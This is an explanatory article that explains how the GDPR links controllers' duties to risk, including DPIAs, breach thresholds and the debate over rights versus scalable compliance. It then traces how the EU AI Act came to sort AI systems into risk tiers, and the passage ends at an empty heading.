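# The GDPR's Risk-Based Approach and the Risk Tiers of the EU AI Act

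## How does the GDPR tie an organisation's duties to risk?

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. It has applied since 25 May 2018, when it replaced a 1995 directive. It covers personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified, directly or by combining it with other information. Anything an organisation does with such data, from collecting to deleting it, counts as processing.

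The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is the organisation or person that decides why and how to process the data, and it has most of the duties. A processor, such as a payroll firm or a cloud host, handles data on a controller's behalf. Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, which investigates complaints, orders changes and imposes fines.

Under Article 5(2), a controller must follow the data protection principles and be able to show that it does. This duty, which lawyers call accountability, replaced much of the paperwork under the 1995 directive, when controllers had a general duty to notify the authorities of their processing. In recital 89 of the GDPR, the legislators called such notification duties "indiscriminate" and said that procedures should instead focus on processing likely to result in a high risk. (Recitals are numbered explanations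 that precede the articles and guide their interpretation but are not binding on their own.) The controller therefore makes the first judgement about how risky its own processing is, and much of what it must do depends on that judgement. *What could possibly go wrong?* (Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, 2025) calls this risk-based approach a pillar of EU data protection law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also ties duties to risk, but the legislators sorted uses of AI into classes in advance.

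### What counts as a risk

The GDPR does not define risk. The usual definition comes from the *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) of the Article 29 Working Party, the body of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced in May 2018. The guidelines define a risk as "a scenario describing an event and its consequences", which the controller estimates by severity and likelihood. Under Recital 76, the controller should judge both from the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The assessment should be "objective" and establish whether the processing involves a risk or a high risk.

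*The Concept of “Risk” in the GDPR* (Efroni, Mischau and colleagues, 2019) collects the regulation's passages on risk. The fullest is recital 75, which lists possible harms: identity theft, fraud, financial loss, discrimination, damage to reputation, loss of professional confidentiality, loss of control over one's data, and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage". It also lists circumstances that are not themselves harms, such as the use of data about children, data on health or political opinions, profiles of people's performance at work, and processing on a large scale. A controller that finds its processing on this list still cannot tell from it how serious the risk is.

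The risk must be to people's "rights and freedoms". The Working Party, repeating a statement it had issued in 2014, took this to mean chiefly privacy and data protection, but also free speech, freedom of movement, liberty, religion and protection from discrimination. A controller therefore has to ask how a leak would harm the people whose data is leaked, whereas an information-security team usually asks about harm to the company. For the same reason, the Working Party wrote, a controller cannot escape its responsibility by insuring itself.

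These rules leave a lot open, and Kloza and colleagues report that controllers often identify risks imprecisely, omit some, confuse key concepts and assess the remaining risks ad hoc. They attribute this to the approach being new and to a shortage of experience and authoritative guidance.

### Which duties change with the risk

Three articles of the GDPR require measures appropriate to the likelihood and severity of the risk. Article 24 requires the controller to take technical and organisational measures to comply with the GDPR and to prove that it does. Article 25 requires the controller to build safeguards in from the start and choose default settings that process only the data it needs. Article 32 concerns security. Under Articles 25 and 32, the controller may also weigh the cost of the measures and the state of the art, which Article 24 does not mention. The Working Party's examples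 of suitable measures for personal data on laptops include full disk encryption, sound key management, access control and secured backups.

Other duties apply only past a threshold. Controllers must keep a record of their processing, but Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff unless the processing is likely to result in a risk, is more than occasional, or includes sensitive data or criminal records. Few organisations handle customer or staff data only occasionally, so the exemption is narrower than the staff limit suggests.

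The GDPR sets two risk thresholds for reporting data breaches. Under Article 33, the controller must report a breach to the supervisory authority, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk. The controller must demonstrate that this exception applies. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them, so that they can take precautions such as changing a password or blocking a card.

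High risk also triggers Articles 35 and 36, on the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and on consulting the authority. Taken together, the thresholds produce three rough levels, although the GDPR has no such table of its own:

| Level | Records, if under 250 staff | After a data breach | Before processing starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk unlikely | None, if the processing is occasional and involves no sensitive data or criminal records | Document it internally | No DPIA |
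| Risk | Keep records | Report to the authority | No DPIA |
| High risk | Keep records | Report to the authority and tell the people affected | Carry out a DPIA; consult the authority if the risk stays high |

The middle level of risk may soon trigger fewer duties. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to raise the limit for the records exemption to 1,000 employees while keeping obligations for high-risk activities, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026). The Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, had yet to give its formal approval, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a separate package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the rules on reporting breaches. According to the compliance company TrustArc, organisations would have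 96 hours instead of 72 and would have to report a breach to the authority only where the risk is high. The Council settled its negotiating position on the GDPR part in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. If both changes became law in this form, an ordinary risk would still affect how much Articles 24, 25 and 32 require but would trigger hardly any duty of its own.

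### The impact assessment, step by step

A controller must carry out a DPIA before it starts any processing that is likely to result in a high risk. Its first task is therefore to find out whether it needs one. Article 35(3) names three cases in which it does:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
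- large-scale processing of sensitive data or of criminal records;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

These are only examples. Each supervisory authority must publish a list of further kinds of processing that require a DPIA, and it may publish another list of kinds that do not. To make the lists consistent, and to help controllers whose processing appears on neither, the Working Party drew up nine criteria:

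1. Evaluation or scoring, including predictions about someone's work, health, finances or behaviour.
2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.
3. Systematic monitoring.
4. Sensitive or highly personal data, which here takes in location, private messages and financial details as well as health or political opinions.
5. Large scale, measured by the number of people, the volume of data, the duration or the geographical area.
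6. Matching or combining datasets in ways that people would not reasonably expect.
7. Data about vulnerable people, meaning anyone who cannot easily refuse, such as children, patients and employees.
8. Innovative use of technology, or new technical or organisational solutions.
9. Processing that itself keeps people from exercising a right or from using a service or a contract, as when a bank checks a credit database before it offers a loan.

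The April 2017 draft had one more criterion, the transfer of data outside the EU. The Working Party dropped it in October, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted at the time.

Under the Working Party's rule of thumb, processing that meets two criteria needs a DPIA in most cases, though one criterion can be enough. A hospital's patient database meets three (sensitive data, vulnerable people, large scale) and needs a DPIA. A single doctor's patient files meet two but do not need a DPIA, because recital 91 exempts them. A controller that meets the criteria but still thinks the risk is not high must write down its reasons and the view of its data protection officer, the adviser whom some organisations have to appoint. The controller makes this initial judgement of risk without counting the safeguards it plans. In case of doubt, the Working Party recommends doing the DPIA.

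Under Article 35(7), a DPIA must contain a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, an assessment of the risks to data subjects, and the measures the controller will take to address those risks. The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the data subjects or their representatives. It must review the DPIA when the risk changes, but it need not publish it.

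Controllers choose how to measure the risk. In March 2026 the EDPB adopted its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), a standard form, for public consultation. It still includes the nine criteria as tick-boxes. In the section on method, controllers explain their own levels of likelihood and severity (often between two and five of each), how these combine, and what level of risk they accept. They rate each risk, add measures, and rate the remaining risk. According to a footnote, a risk with very severe consequences may be unacceptable even if it is unlikely to occur. At the end, the controller ticks one of four outcomes: abandon the processing, consult the authority, go ahead, or go ahead on conditions.

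Under Article 36, a controller must consult the supervisory authority if the controller cannot find measures that reduce a high risk to an acceptable level and still wants to proceed. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice. It can also use its other powers, including a ban. A controller that skips a required DPIA, does it badly or fails to consult risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two Belgian airports received such fines in 2022 for inadequate DPIAs, according to Kloza and colleagues.

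### An invented example: screening job applications

Suppose that a retail chain receives 6,000 job applications a year, each from a different person. Software scores them and rejects the weakest without any human involvement. (The chain and all its figures are invented.)

Three of the nine criteria clearly apply. The software scores people, makes decisions that significantly affect them, and prevents some of them from entering into a contract. Three more are arguable. The GDPR sets no number for "large scale". Applicants are not yet employees, though the imbalance of power is similar. Whether scoring software still counts as innovative is a matter of opinion. The remaining three do not apply as long as the chain monitors nobody, asks for no sensitive data and adds no data from other sources. The chain needs a DPIA because the processing meets more criteria than the rule of thumb requires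 and also fits the first case in Article 35(3).

Suppose tests show a wrongful rejection rate of 2%, meaning that out of every hundred applicants, the software turns away two who meet the job's requirements. With 6,000 applicants a year, that is 0.02 × 6,000 = 120 people a year, or more than two a week.

Two managers at the chain could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether that risk is high. Suppose the chain rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, multiplies the two, and treats 8 or more as high. One manager reasons that a given applicant has only a 2% chance of wrongful rejection, which is unlikely (1), and can apply elsewhere, which makes the harm limited (2), so the score is 2. The other reasons that wrongful rejections are certain to happen every year (4) and that a lost job can mean months without income (3), so the score is 12. They differ on whether to measure likelihood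 per applicant or per year and on how bad it is to miss out on a job, and the GDPR settles neither point.

Safeguards do not necessarily bring the two managers' assessments into line. If a recruiter rereads every rejection and corrects three out of four of the wrongful ones, 30 people a year are still wrongly rejected. The first manager already considered the risk low. The second still considers wrongful rejection certain to happen, so the score stays at 12 and the chain has to consult the authority or give up the plan.

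The Working Party's guidelines support the second manager. Their examples of unacceptable remaining risk include consequences such as a layoff or "financial jeopardy", and cases where it seems obvious that the harm will occur. The EDPB's footnote would also matter if most of the 120 belonged to one ethnic group, because the harm would then include discrimination and might deserve a 4 for severity. The first manager's method would still give only 1 × 4 = 4, well below the line. The authority sees the assessment only if the chain consults the authority or the authority asks for the document. A controller that rates its own risk as low has no duty to send the DPIA to anyone, so a rating that is too low may be discovered only after a complaint or an inspection.

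A small shop that holds the names, email addresses and past orders of 400 customers has much less to do. Ireland's supervisory authority, the Data Protection Commission, rates routine customer account details below large, complex or sensitive processing in its *Risk based approach*. If the shop only sends everyone the same newsletter, it meets none of the nine criteria and needs no DPIA. Sensible passwords and an encrypted laptop may be all the security Article 32 requires, and if a thief takes the laptop but cannot read the disk, the shop will probably not have to report the theft to the authority. Under the present rules, it must still keep a record of its processing because it uses the list regularly. It also needs a legal ground for holding the data, and its customers have the same right to a copy of their data as applicants to the retail chain. Lawyers disagree about how far a low risk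 may lighten duties like these last two.

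## What may risk change, and what must stay fixed?

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. During the four years of negotiations that followed, companies and their advisers argued for lighter duties where processing carried little risk. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within an American law firm, promoted risk management as a way to put broad privacy principles into practice, for instance in *A Risk-based Approach to Privacy* (2014).

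Some advocates of big data, the analysis of very large datasets, wanted a bigger change. European law requires an organisation to have a purpose and a legal ground before it collects personal data, but people who search huge datasets for unexpected patterns cannot always name the purpose in advance. Craig Mundie, an adviser at Microsoft, argued in *Privacy Pragmatism* (2014) that the law should regulate how organisations use data more than how they collect it. If the law covered only harmful uses, a company could record where everyone goes as long as it didn't use the records in ways that hurt somebody.

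### The line that the authorities drew in 2014

The EU's data protection authorities responded on 30 May 2014 in the Article 29 Working Party's *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection* (WP 218). They objected that others were "increasingly and wrongly" presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to established rights and principles. They did not object to the approach itself. The 1995 directive already tied security measures to risk, provided for prior checks on risky processing and set stricter rules for sensitive data.

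According to the Working Party, whatever the level of risk, data subjects keep their rights, including access, rectification, erasure, objection, portability and transparency. The core principles also stay the same. For example, a controller must have a legitimate ground, collect no more data than it needs and keep to its stated purpose. Risk may change the work a controller does to comply: impact assessments, data protection by design, breach notification, security and certification. Small, simple, low-risk processing may not need all of these. Every controller must still be able to show that it complies, and must document its processing "at least to some extent".

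The Working Party also said that a controller should consider every potential or actual adverse effect, not only damage. These range from effects on one person to general effects on society, such as a loss of trust. The controller may not count its own interests in the assessment, so the retail chain with the screening software cannot lower its risk score by pointing to the time the software saves recruiters. That saving matters only to the separate question of whether the chain has a legal ground for the processing.

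The principles are harder to hold fixed than the rights. The Working Party said they should remain the same, but in the same passage called them "inherently scalable", because words such as "adequate", "reasonable" and "necessary" leave room for circumstances. Under Article 6(1)(f), a controller may process data for its legitimate interests unless the data subject's interests override them, so a low impact on people can make the processing lawful. Risk can therefore affect whether a controller may process data, as well as how much paperwork it must do.

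### Is the risk a failure to comply, or something more?

In *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), Raphaël Gellert offered a way to reconcile risk with rights, arguing that the risk a controller has to assess is the risk of not complying with the GDPR. The event is a breach of the rules, and the consequence is its effect on people's rights. On this reading, the retail chain should ask how likely it is to deny applicants their right to human review, or to keep their data too long, and how badly each failure would affect them. A low risk could then never justify ignoring a right, because ignoring it would itself raise the risk. In a 2016 article, Gellert had argued that the rights-based and risk-based approaches have more in common than their supporters admit, since both involve balancing interests.

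Article 35(7) of the GDPR gives this reading some support, because it requires the measures in a DPIA both to protect personal data and to demonstrate compliance. But it also requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality, which are legal requirements, and a separate assessment of risks. If risk only meant non-compliance, much of the second assessment would repeat the first. The harms in recital 75 are also hard to fit into this reading. The chain could follow every specific rule and still turn away qualified people, who would lose income. Gellert's reading covers that harm only if the GDPR's general duty of fairness is broad enough to make it a breach.

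In *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation*, Claudia Quelle (2018) argued that controllers must look past compliance to the substance of people's rights. (The article republishes a 2017 chapter, so the two are one contribution to the debate.) Quelle described the risk-based approach as a duty to calibrate the law's norms to the risks for individuals, and saw promise in it because a controller that thinks about real effects may protect people better than one that only follows a checklist. The danger is that it lets the controller second-guess the legislator. The GDPR's rules already balance the interests of those who use data against those of the people the data concerns. When a controller asks whether a rule does too much or too little in its own case, it reweighs those interests despite having a stake in the outcome.

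Quelle's other objection is to the 2014 line itself. Some duties require reasonable efforts, and a controller can scale those. Others, including the duty to honour the right of access, require a result. Quelle noted that the Working Party did not acknowledge the tension between this right and scalable compliance measures. Quelle gives the example of a passenger who asks a train operator for her travel data only so that her employer will reimburse her commute. Holding a list of her journeys may cause little harm, but to answer her the operator must be able to find every journey linked to her, check who she is and reply, normally within a month. An operator that had cut its records and procedures to match the low risk might be unable to do so. A right that applies at every level of risk therefore sets, in practice, a minimum for the compliance measures that support it.

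Some rights are less rigid. Under Article 14, a controller that obtained data from someone else need not inform the data subject if this would take disproportionate effort, and under Article 17(2) it need take only "reasonable steps" to tell other controllers about a request for erasure. Nadezhda Purtova went further in *The law of everything* (2018). According to Quelle, Purtova argues that data protection law cannot work without scaling, and that the EU's Court of Justice already applies particular provisions proportionately. Purtova starts from the breadth of personal data, a category that may come to include almost all information. That is a good reason for flexibility, but it does not show that controllers should be the ones to exercise it.

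### Can a controller measure a risk to a right?

Milda Macenaite traced the growing role of risk in data protection law and called the change "riskification" in a 2017 article. Risk management came to the field from areas such as engineering and insurance, where people can count losses, but harms to rights can't be counted in the same way. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi treat identifying a risk to a right as a separate problem that comes before scoring its likelihood and severity. They found that controllers often name risks imprecisely or leave them out.

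One difficulty is that deciding whether an interference with a right is justified requires a legal judgement. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a case about an employer that read a worker's private messages, a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in 2016, but the Grand Chamber found one in 2017 on the same facts. A controller has to make this kind of judgement before the processing starts, usually without hearing the other side. Quelle notes that Niels van Dijk, Gellert and Kjetil Rommetveit compared controllers in this position to a court for "upstream adjudication" in *A risk to a right?* (2015).

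Maria Eduarda Gonçalves compared the GDPR's method with environmental impact assessment, which shows how little outside scrutiny a DPIA receives. Under EU environmental law, a developer writes the report on its own project, just as a controller writes its own DPIA. But a public authority must then invite public comments and consider them along with the report before deciding whether to approve the project. A controller can keep its DPIA to itself unless it concludes that a high risk remains.

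Authorities can still disagree with the controller's assessment afterwards. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low but still received a fine under Article 35, according to *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026). Such fines are a check on self-assessment, but they usually come too late for the people whose data the controller has already processed.

### Data transfers: a rule without a risk threshold

The most practical dispute over the limits of the risk-based approach concerned transfers of data outside the EU. Under Articles 44 to 50 of the GDPR, personal data must keep its level of protection when it leaves. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transfers to the United States, largely because American intelligence agencies had broad access to data and Europeans lacked an effective remedy. Many companies kept using American services, arguing that the agencies were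 very unlikely to want, say, the browsing records of visitors to an ordinary website.

Austria's data protection authority rejected that argument in April 2022, in a case about Google Analytics. Google had argued for a risk-based reading of the transfer rules. The authority replied that the legislators had written risk into certain articles, including 24, 25, 32 and 35, but not into Article 44. A small chance of surveillance therefore could not excuse a transfer that lacked adequate protection.

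This test is firmer than the Working Party's division between rights and compliance measures, in which transfers have no obvious place. It depends only on whether the article in question mentions risk. Its weakness is that applying it to the facts can still require a judgment about probability. In recommendations of 2021, the EDPB accepted that an exporter could go ahead without extra safeguards if it had no reason to believe that the problematic foreign law would apply in practice to its data. The exporter has to document this and cannot merely guess that nobody will be interested, but someone still has to judge how the foreign authorities are likely to behave. Since July 2023, an arrangement has allowed transfers to American companies that join it, so the dispute now matters less for the United States than for countries without such an arrangement.

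### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The same argument has returned in the effort to simplify the GDPR. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics that drafts legislative proposals, has called for the regulation to be more risk-based. The Commission began by proposing, in May 2025, that organisations with fewer than 750 staff should have to keep records only of processing likely to result in a high risk. Parliament has since voted to raise the limit to 1,000.

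Record-keeping is a compliance measure, so scaling it does not directly reduce anyone's rights. But the plan goes further than the Working Party did in 2014. The Working Party wanted every controller to keep some documentation, partly because records help people exercise their rights. A company with 900 employees and no list of its databases may struggle to answer an access request completely.

The Digital Omnibus affects more of the regulation. The member states were due to agree on a position in June 2026, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by AAVIT, a Czech industry association. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the governments' ambassadors failed to reach agreement on 7 October but settled their position on 21 October. One late change would require the Commission to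 report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. The details below come from the Council of the EU's draft of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), and the October wording may differ.

| Subject | Change in the June draft | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting breaches to the authority (Article 33) | Only if a high risk is likely, within 96 hours | A compliance measure, scaled to risk |
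| DPIAs (Article 35) | EU-wide lists, template and method; same high-risk threshold | A compliance measure, made more uniform |
| Informing people when collecting their data (Article 13) | An exemption for some simple processing where a high risk is unlikely | A right, scaled to risk |
| Requests for access (Articles 12 and 15) | Refusal or a fee if the controller can show abusive intent | A right, limited by the person's conduct |

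The change to breach reporting is consistent with the Working Party's 2014 position, which included breach notification among the measures that could vary. Emerging Europe's *Personal data, breach reporting, and AI governance* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, also favour a higher threshold. Controllers would still have to document every breach. At present, however, an authority hears of many breaches that the controller considers an ordinary risk, and under Article 34 it can order the controller to warn the people affected if it thinks the risk is high. Under the draft, a controller that underestimates the risk would tell neither the authority nor the people affected. To reduce such errors, the EDPB would publish lists of circumstances in which a high risk is or is not likely.

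For DPIAs, the draft moves some of the judgement from the controller to the EDPB. Two EU-wide lists, one of processing that needs a DPIA and one of processing that does not, would replace the national lists. The Commission proposed that the EDPB draft the lists and that the Commission review and adopt them. The Council of the EU gave the decision to the EDPB and left the Commission the option of making the template binding. A common method could also settle questions that controllers now answer for themselves, such as whether the retail chain should measure the likelihood of a wrongful rejection per applicant or per year.

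The exemption from Article 13 is the clearest departure from the position of the Working Party, which listed transparency among both the rights and the principles that hold at every level of risk. Article 13 requires a controller to tell people, when it collects their data, who it is, why it wants the data, how long it will keep it and what rights they have. The June draft would let a controller skip this if it deals with people directly and can reasonably assume that they know who it is and what the data is for. The processing would also have to be simple and small in scale, involve no sensitive data and be unlikely to result in a high risk. The Council of the EU gave sports clubs that manage their memberships as an example and ruled out employment.

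A small shop with 400 customers might qualify for the exemption. It would lose the exemption if it passed its customers' addresses to anyone else, probably including an outside mailing service, because the GDPR's definition of a recipient includes processors. The retail chain could not use the exemption for its job applicants. The shop's customers would keep their right of access, but some would no longer receive the notice telling them about it.

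The limit on access requests depends on why people make them. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. The Commission proposed to let controllers refuse, or charge for, requests that abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A train operator might have relied on that wording against Quelle's passenger. The June draft would instead require the operator to demonstrate an abusive intention, which is much harder to do when the passenger is claiming travel costs.

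A change in what counts as personal data could affect rights more than any of these, because data outside the definition carries no GDPR rights. White reports that the Council kept the existing definition in October, while Rijo describes the agreed text as containing a relative one. A new article in the June draft helps explain the difference. It covers pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes. Under that article, the same data may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. In 2014 the Working Party treated pseudonymisation as a useful safeguard that did not by itself justify lighter accountability duties.

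Germany's governing parties went further in their 2025 coalition agreement, which set out to have low-risk processing removed from the GDPR altogether. A full exemption would be hard to reconcile with Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above ordinary legislation. Article 8 requires that data be processed fairly, for specified purposes and on a legitimate basis, and gives everyone a right to access and correct data about them. It makes no exception for low risk, although the Charter allows proportionate limits on rights. The Charter does not mention breach reports or the right to data portability, so legislators have more freedom to scale these to risk than they have with the right of access.

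Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council settled its own in October. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June that largely preserves the safeguards for data subjects' rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, Rijo reports, so the Article 13 exemption could still change or disappear.

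## How did risk come to sort AI systems into tiers?

The GDPR leaves controllers to rate risk themselves, while the AI Act relies mainly on lists. It bans certain practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency about some others and leaves the rest largely alone. A company whose system is on one of the lists can seldom avoid the rules by arguing that its own system poses little risk. Officials and legislators took about five years to settle on this arrangement.

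### From criticality levels to a law

Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel of experts that advised the federal government, proposed an early version of the tiers in October 2019. Its five levels of "criticality" for algorithmic systems rose with the likelihood and severity of possible harm. Systems at the lowest level needed no special rules. Higher levels brought transparency duties and a published risk assessment, then approval before use, then continuous supervision, and finally a full or partial ban. The panel wanted the risk assessment to go further than a DPIA, covering dangers outside data protection and systems that process no personal data.

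The European Commission mentioned the five levels in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020 but proposed only two, high-risk and everything else. An application would be high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way that carried significant risk. Hospital software that books appointments would not normally qualify, because its mistakes rarely do serious harm. The White Paper also allowed some uses to count as high-risk in any sector, such as hiring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), according to *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, an article by the digital rights organisation Access Now. The retail chain's screening software would have needed that exception to count as high-risk, because the Commission did not name retail as a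 risky sector.

A 2020 study for the European Parliament examined the GDPR's effect on AI. As Access Now quotes it, the study envisaged a risk-based approach that would create "a sustainable ecology of information" instead of granting individuals entitlements. No other document in this sequence connects the GDPR so closely with a risk-based approach to AI. But the study came from Parliament's advisers, not from the Commission, which wrote the proposal for the AI Act.

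The Commission published that proposal on 21 April 2021. It had compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. It chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest, which it considered proportionate. The proposal replaced the two-part test with annexes listing product laws and particular uses, including recruitment. It distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, added minimal risk as a fourth category. The Commission's public explanations use the well-known four-level pyramid, but the articles of the Act define no "limited" or "minimal" class.

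Parliament and the Council changed the tiers considerably before they adopted the Act in June 2024. They increased the number of bans from four to eight. The draft prohibited manipulative systems only if someone used them "in order to" distort behaviour, but the adopted ban also covers systems that have this effect. The ban on social scoring, which first applied only to public authorities, now applies to companies too. The legislators also added an exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk, a chapter on general-purpose models and, on Parliament's initiative, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

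### The tiers after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, mainly by postponing the high-risk duties, which had been due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

| Part of the Act | Where to find it | Applies from |
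|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Article 5 | 2 February 2025; the two newest bans, 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Articles 51 to 56 | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with four more months for older systems to start marking AI-generated content |
| High-risk systems, by use | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, by product | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

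Under the definition in Article 3(2), risk depends both on how likely a harm is and on how serious it would be. These two factors matter when the Commission revises the lists and when a provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, manages the risks of a high-risk system, but nobody has to calculate them to find a system's tier.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and predicting crime based only on a person's profile. It also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, inferring emotions at work or in education (except for medical or safety reasons), and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. Police may use live remote biometric identification in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding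 a missing person. The newest bans cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's public guide, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices because it counts these two as one.

Some bans still require a judgement about risk. The ban on manipulation, for example, applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. When an image generator was not made for intimate images, its provider breaks the new ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

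**High-risk products.** An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that the laws listed in Annex I cover and require an outside body to assess. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as one example. The 2026 amendments narrowed this category. Software that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The legislators explained in a recital of the amending regulation that the old definition risked extending the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". They also removed machinery from most of the Act and required the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation.

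Annex III lists particular high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use in one of these areas if it is at least as risky as those already listed, and may remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet one of four conditions:

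- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews the result;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

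Article 50 sets transparency duties for providers and deployers. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content. Deployers, the people or organizations that use a system under their own authority, must disclose deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them. These duties can apply in addition to those for high-risk systems.

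Large language models and other general-purpose models have too many uses for legislators to sort them by use. According to European Parliament Research, the legislators regulated them by their capabilities instead. All providers of these models have basic duties, such as documentation, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce large-scale dangers. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model is still a high-risk system in its own right.

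### The debt to product-safety law

Since the 1980s, EU product-safety laws have set general requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised "harmonised standard", authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer then checks the product against the requirements, a step known as conformity assessment. For riskier products, an independent "notified body" takes part. The manufacturer attaches the CE marking to show that the product complies, and market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale.

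High-risk AI systems go through much the same procedure. Of those listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need assessment by a notified body, according to the European Union's amending regulation. Providers of the others assess their own systems.

The AI Act borrows some of its wording from EU product-safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that the Commission took much of the draft's text from a 2008 decision that serves as a template for such laws. During the negotiations, Parliament added a definition of risk that matches the one in the 2017 regulation on medical devices almost word for word, whereas the GDPR does not define risk. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires a provider to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and inform users. The rules on machinery and medical devices follow the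 same order.

Product law offers a precedent for the tiers. The medical devices regulation has four classes, from simple items such as bandages to implants such as pacemakers, with stricter outside checks for the higher classes. A manufacturer finds its device's class by applying the legislators' rules, much as an AI provider checks whether its system is listed in Annex III. The similarity alone does not prove borrowing, but the drafters certainly knew the medical devices regulation, because Annex I of the AI Act lists it.

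The high-risk tier also depends in practice on standards and national authorities. Legislators cited delays in both when they postponed the tier's duties in 2026.

### The debt to the GDPR

The AI Act refers to the GDPR often, but many of the references only keep the two laws compatible. Article 2(7), for instance, leaves data protection law in force wherever an AI system uses personal data. Other provisions build on the GDPR more directly:

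- The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, where the term means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict performance at work. Since profiling rules out the exemption in Article 6(3), a GDPR concept helps to decide which systems are high-risk.
- Under Article 26(9), a deployer that has to carry out a DPIA must use the information that the provider supplies about the system.
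- Under Article 27, a deployer that has to carry out a FRIA can reuse parts of its DPIA.

These provisions show that the drafters fitted the Act around the GDPR's existing duties. They are weaker evidence of where the tiers came from, because the exemption and the FRIA were both added during the negotiations, after the Commission had already proposed sorting systems by risk.

In early 2021, before the AI Act was proposed, Access Now wrote that it had heard "numerous references" to the GDPR as the model for a risk-based AI law. The comparison was probably common in the debate, since Access Now was arguing against the idea and had no obvious reason to invent the references. But Access Now did not name the people who made them or say whether any of them worked on the draft, so its report does not show whether the comparison guided the drafters.

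The AI Act also resembles data protection guidance in places where no source is cited. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to look at sensitive data, the number of people affected, vulnerability, imbalances of power and whether people can opt out. The Working Party's nine criteria for a DPIA include many of the same factors. But anyone listing the dangers of automated decisions might choose these factors independently, and Article 7 adds others, including whether a harm is reversible and the size of the system's benefits.

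### Who rates the risk

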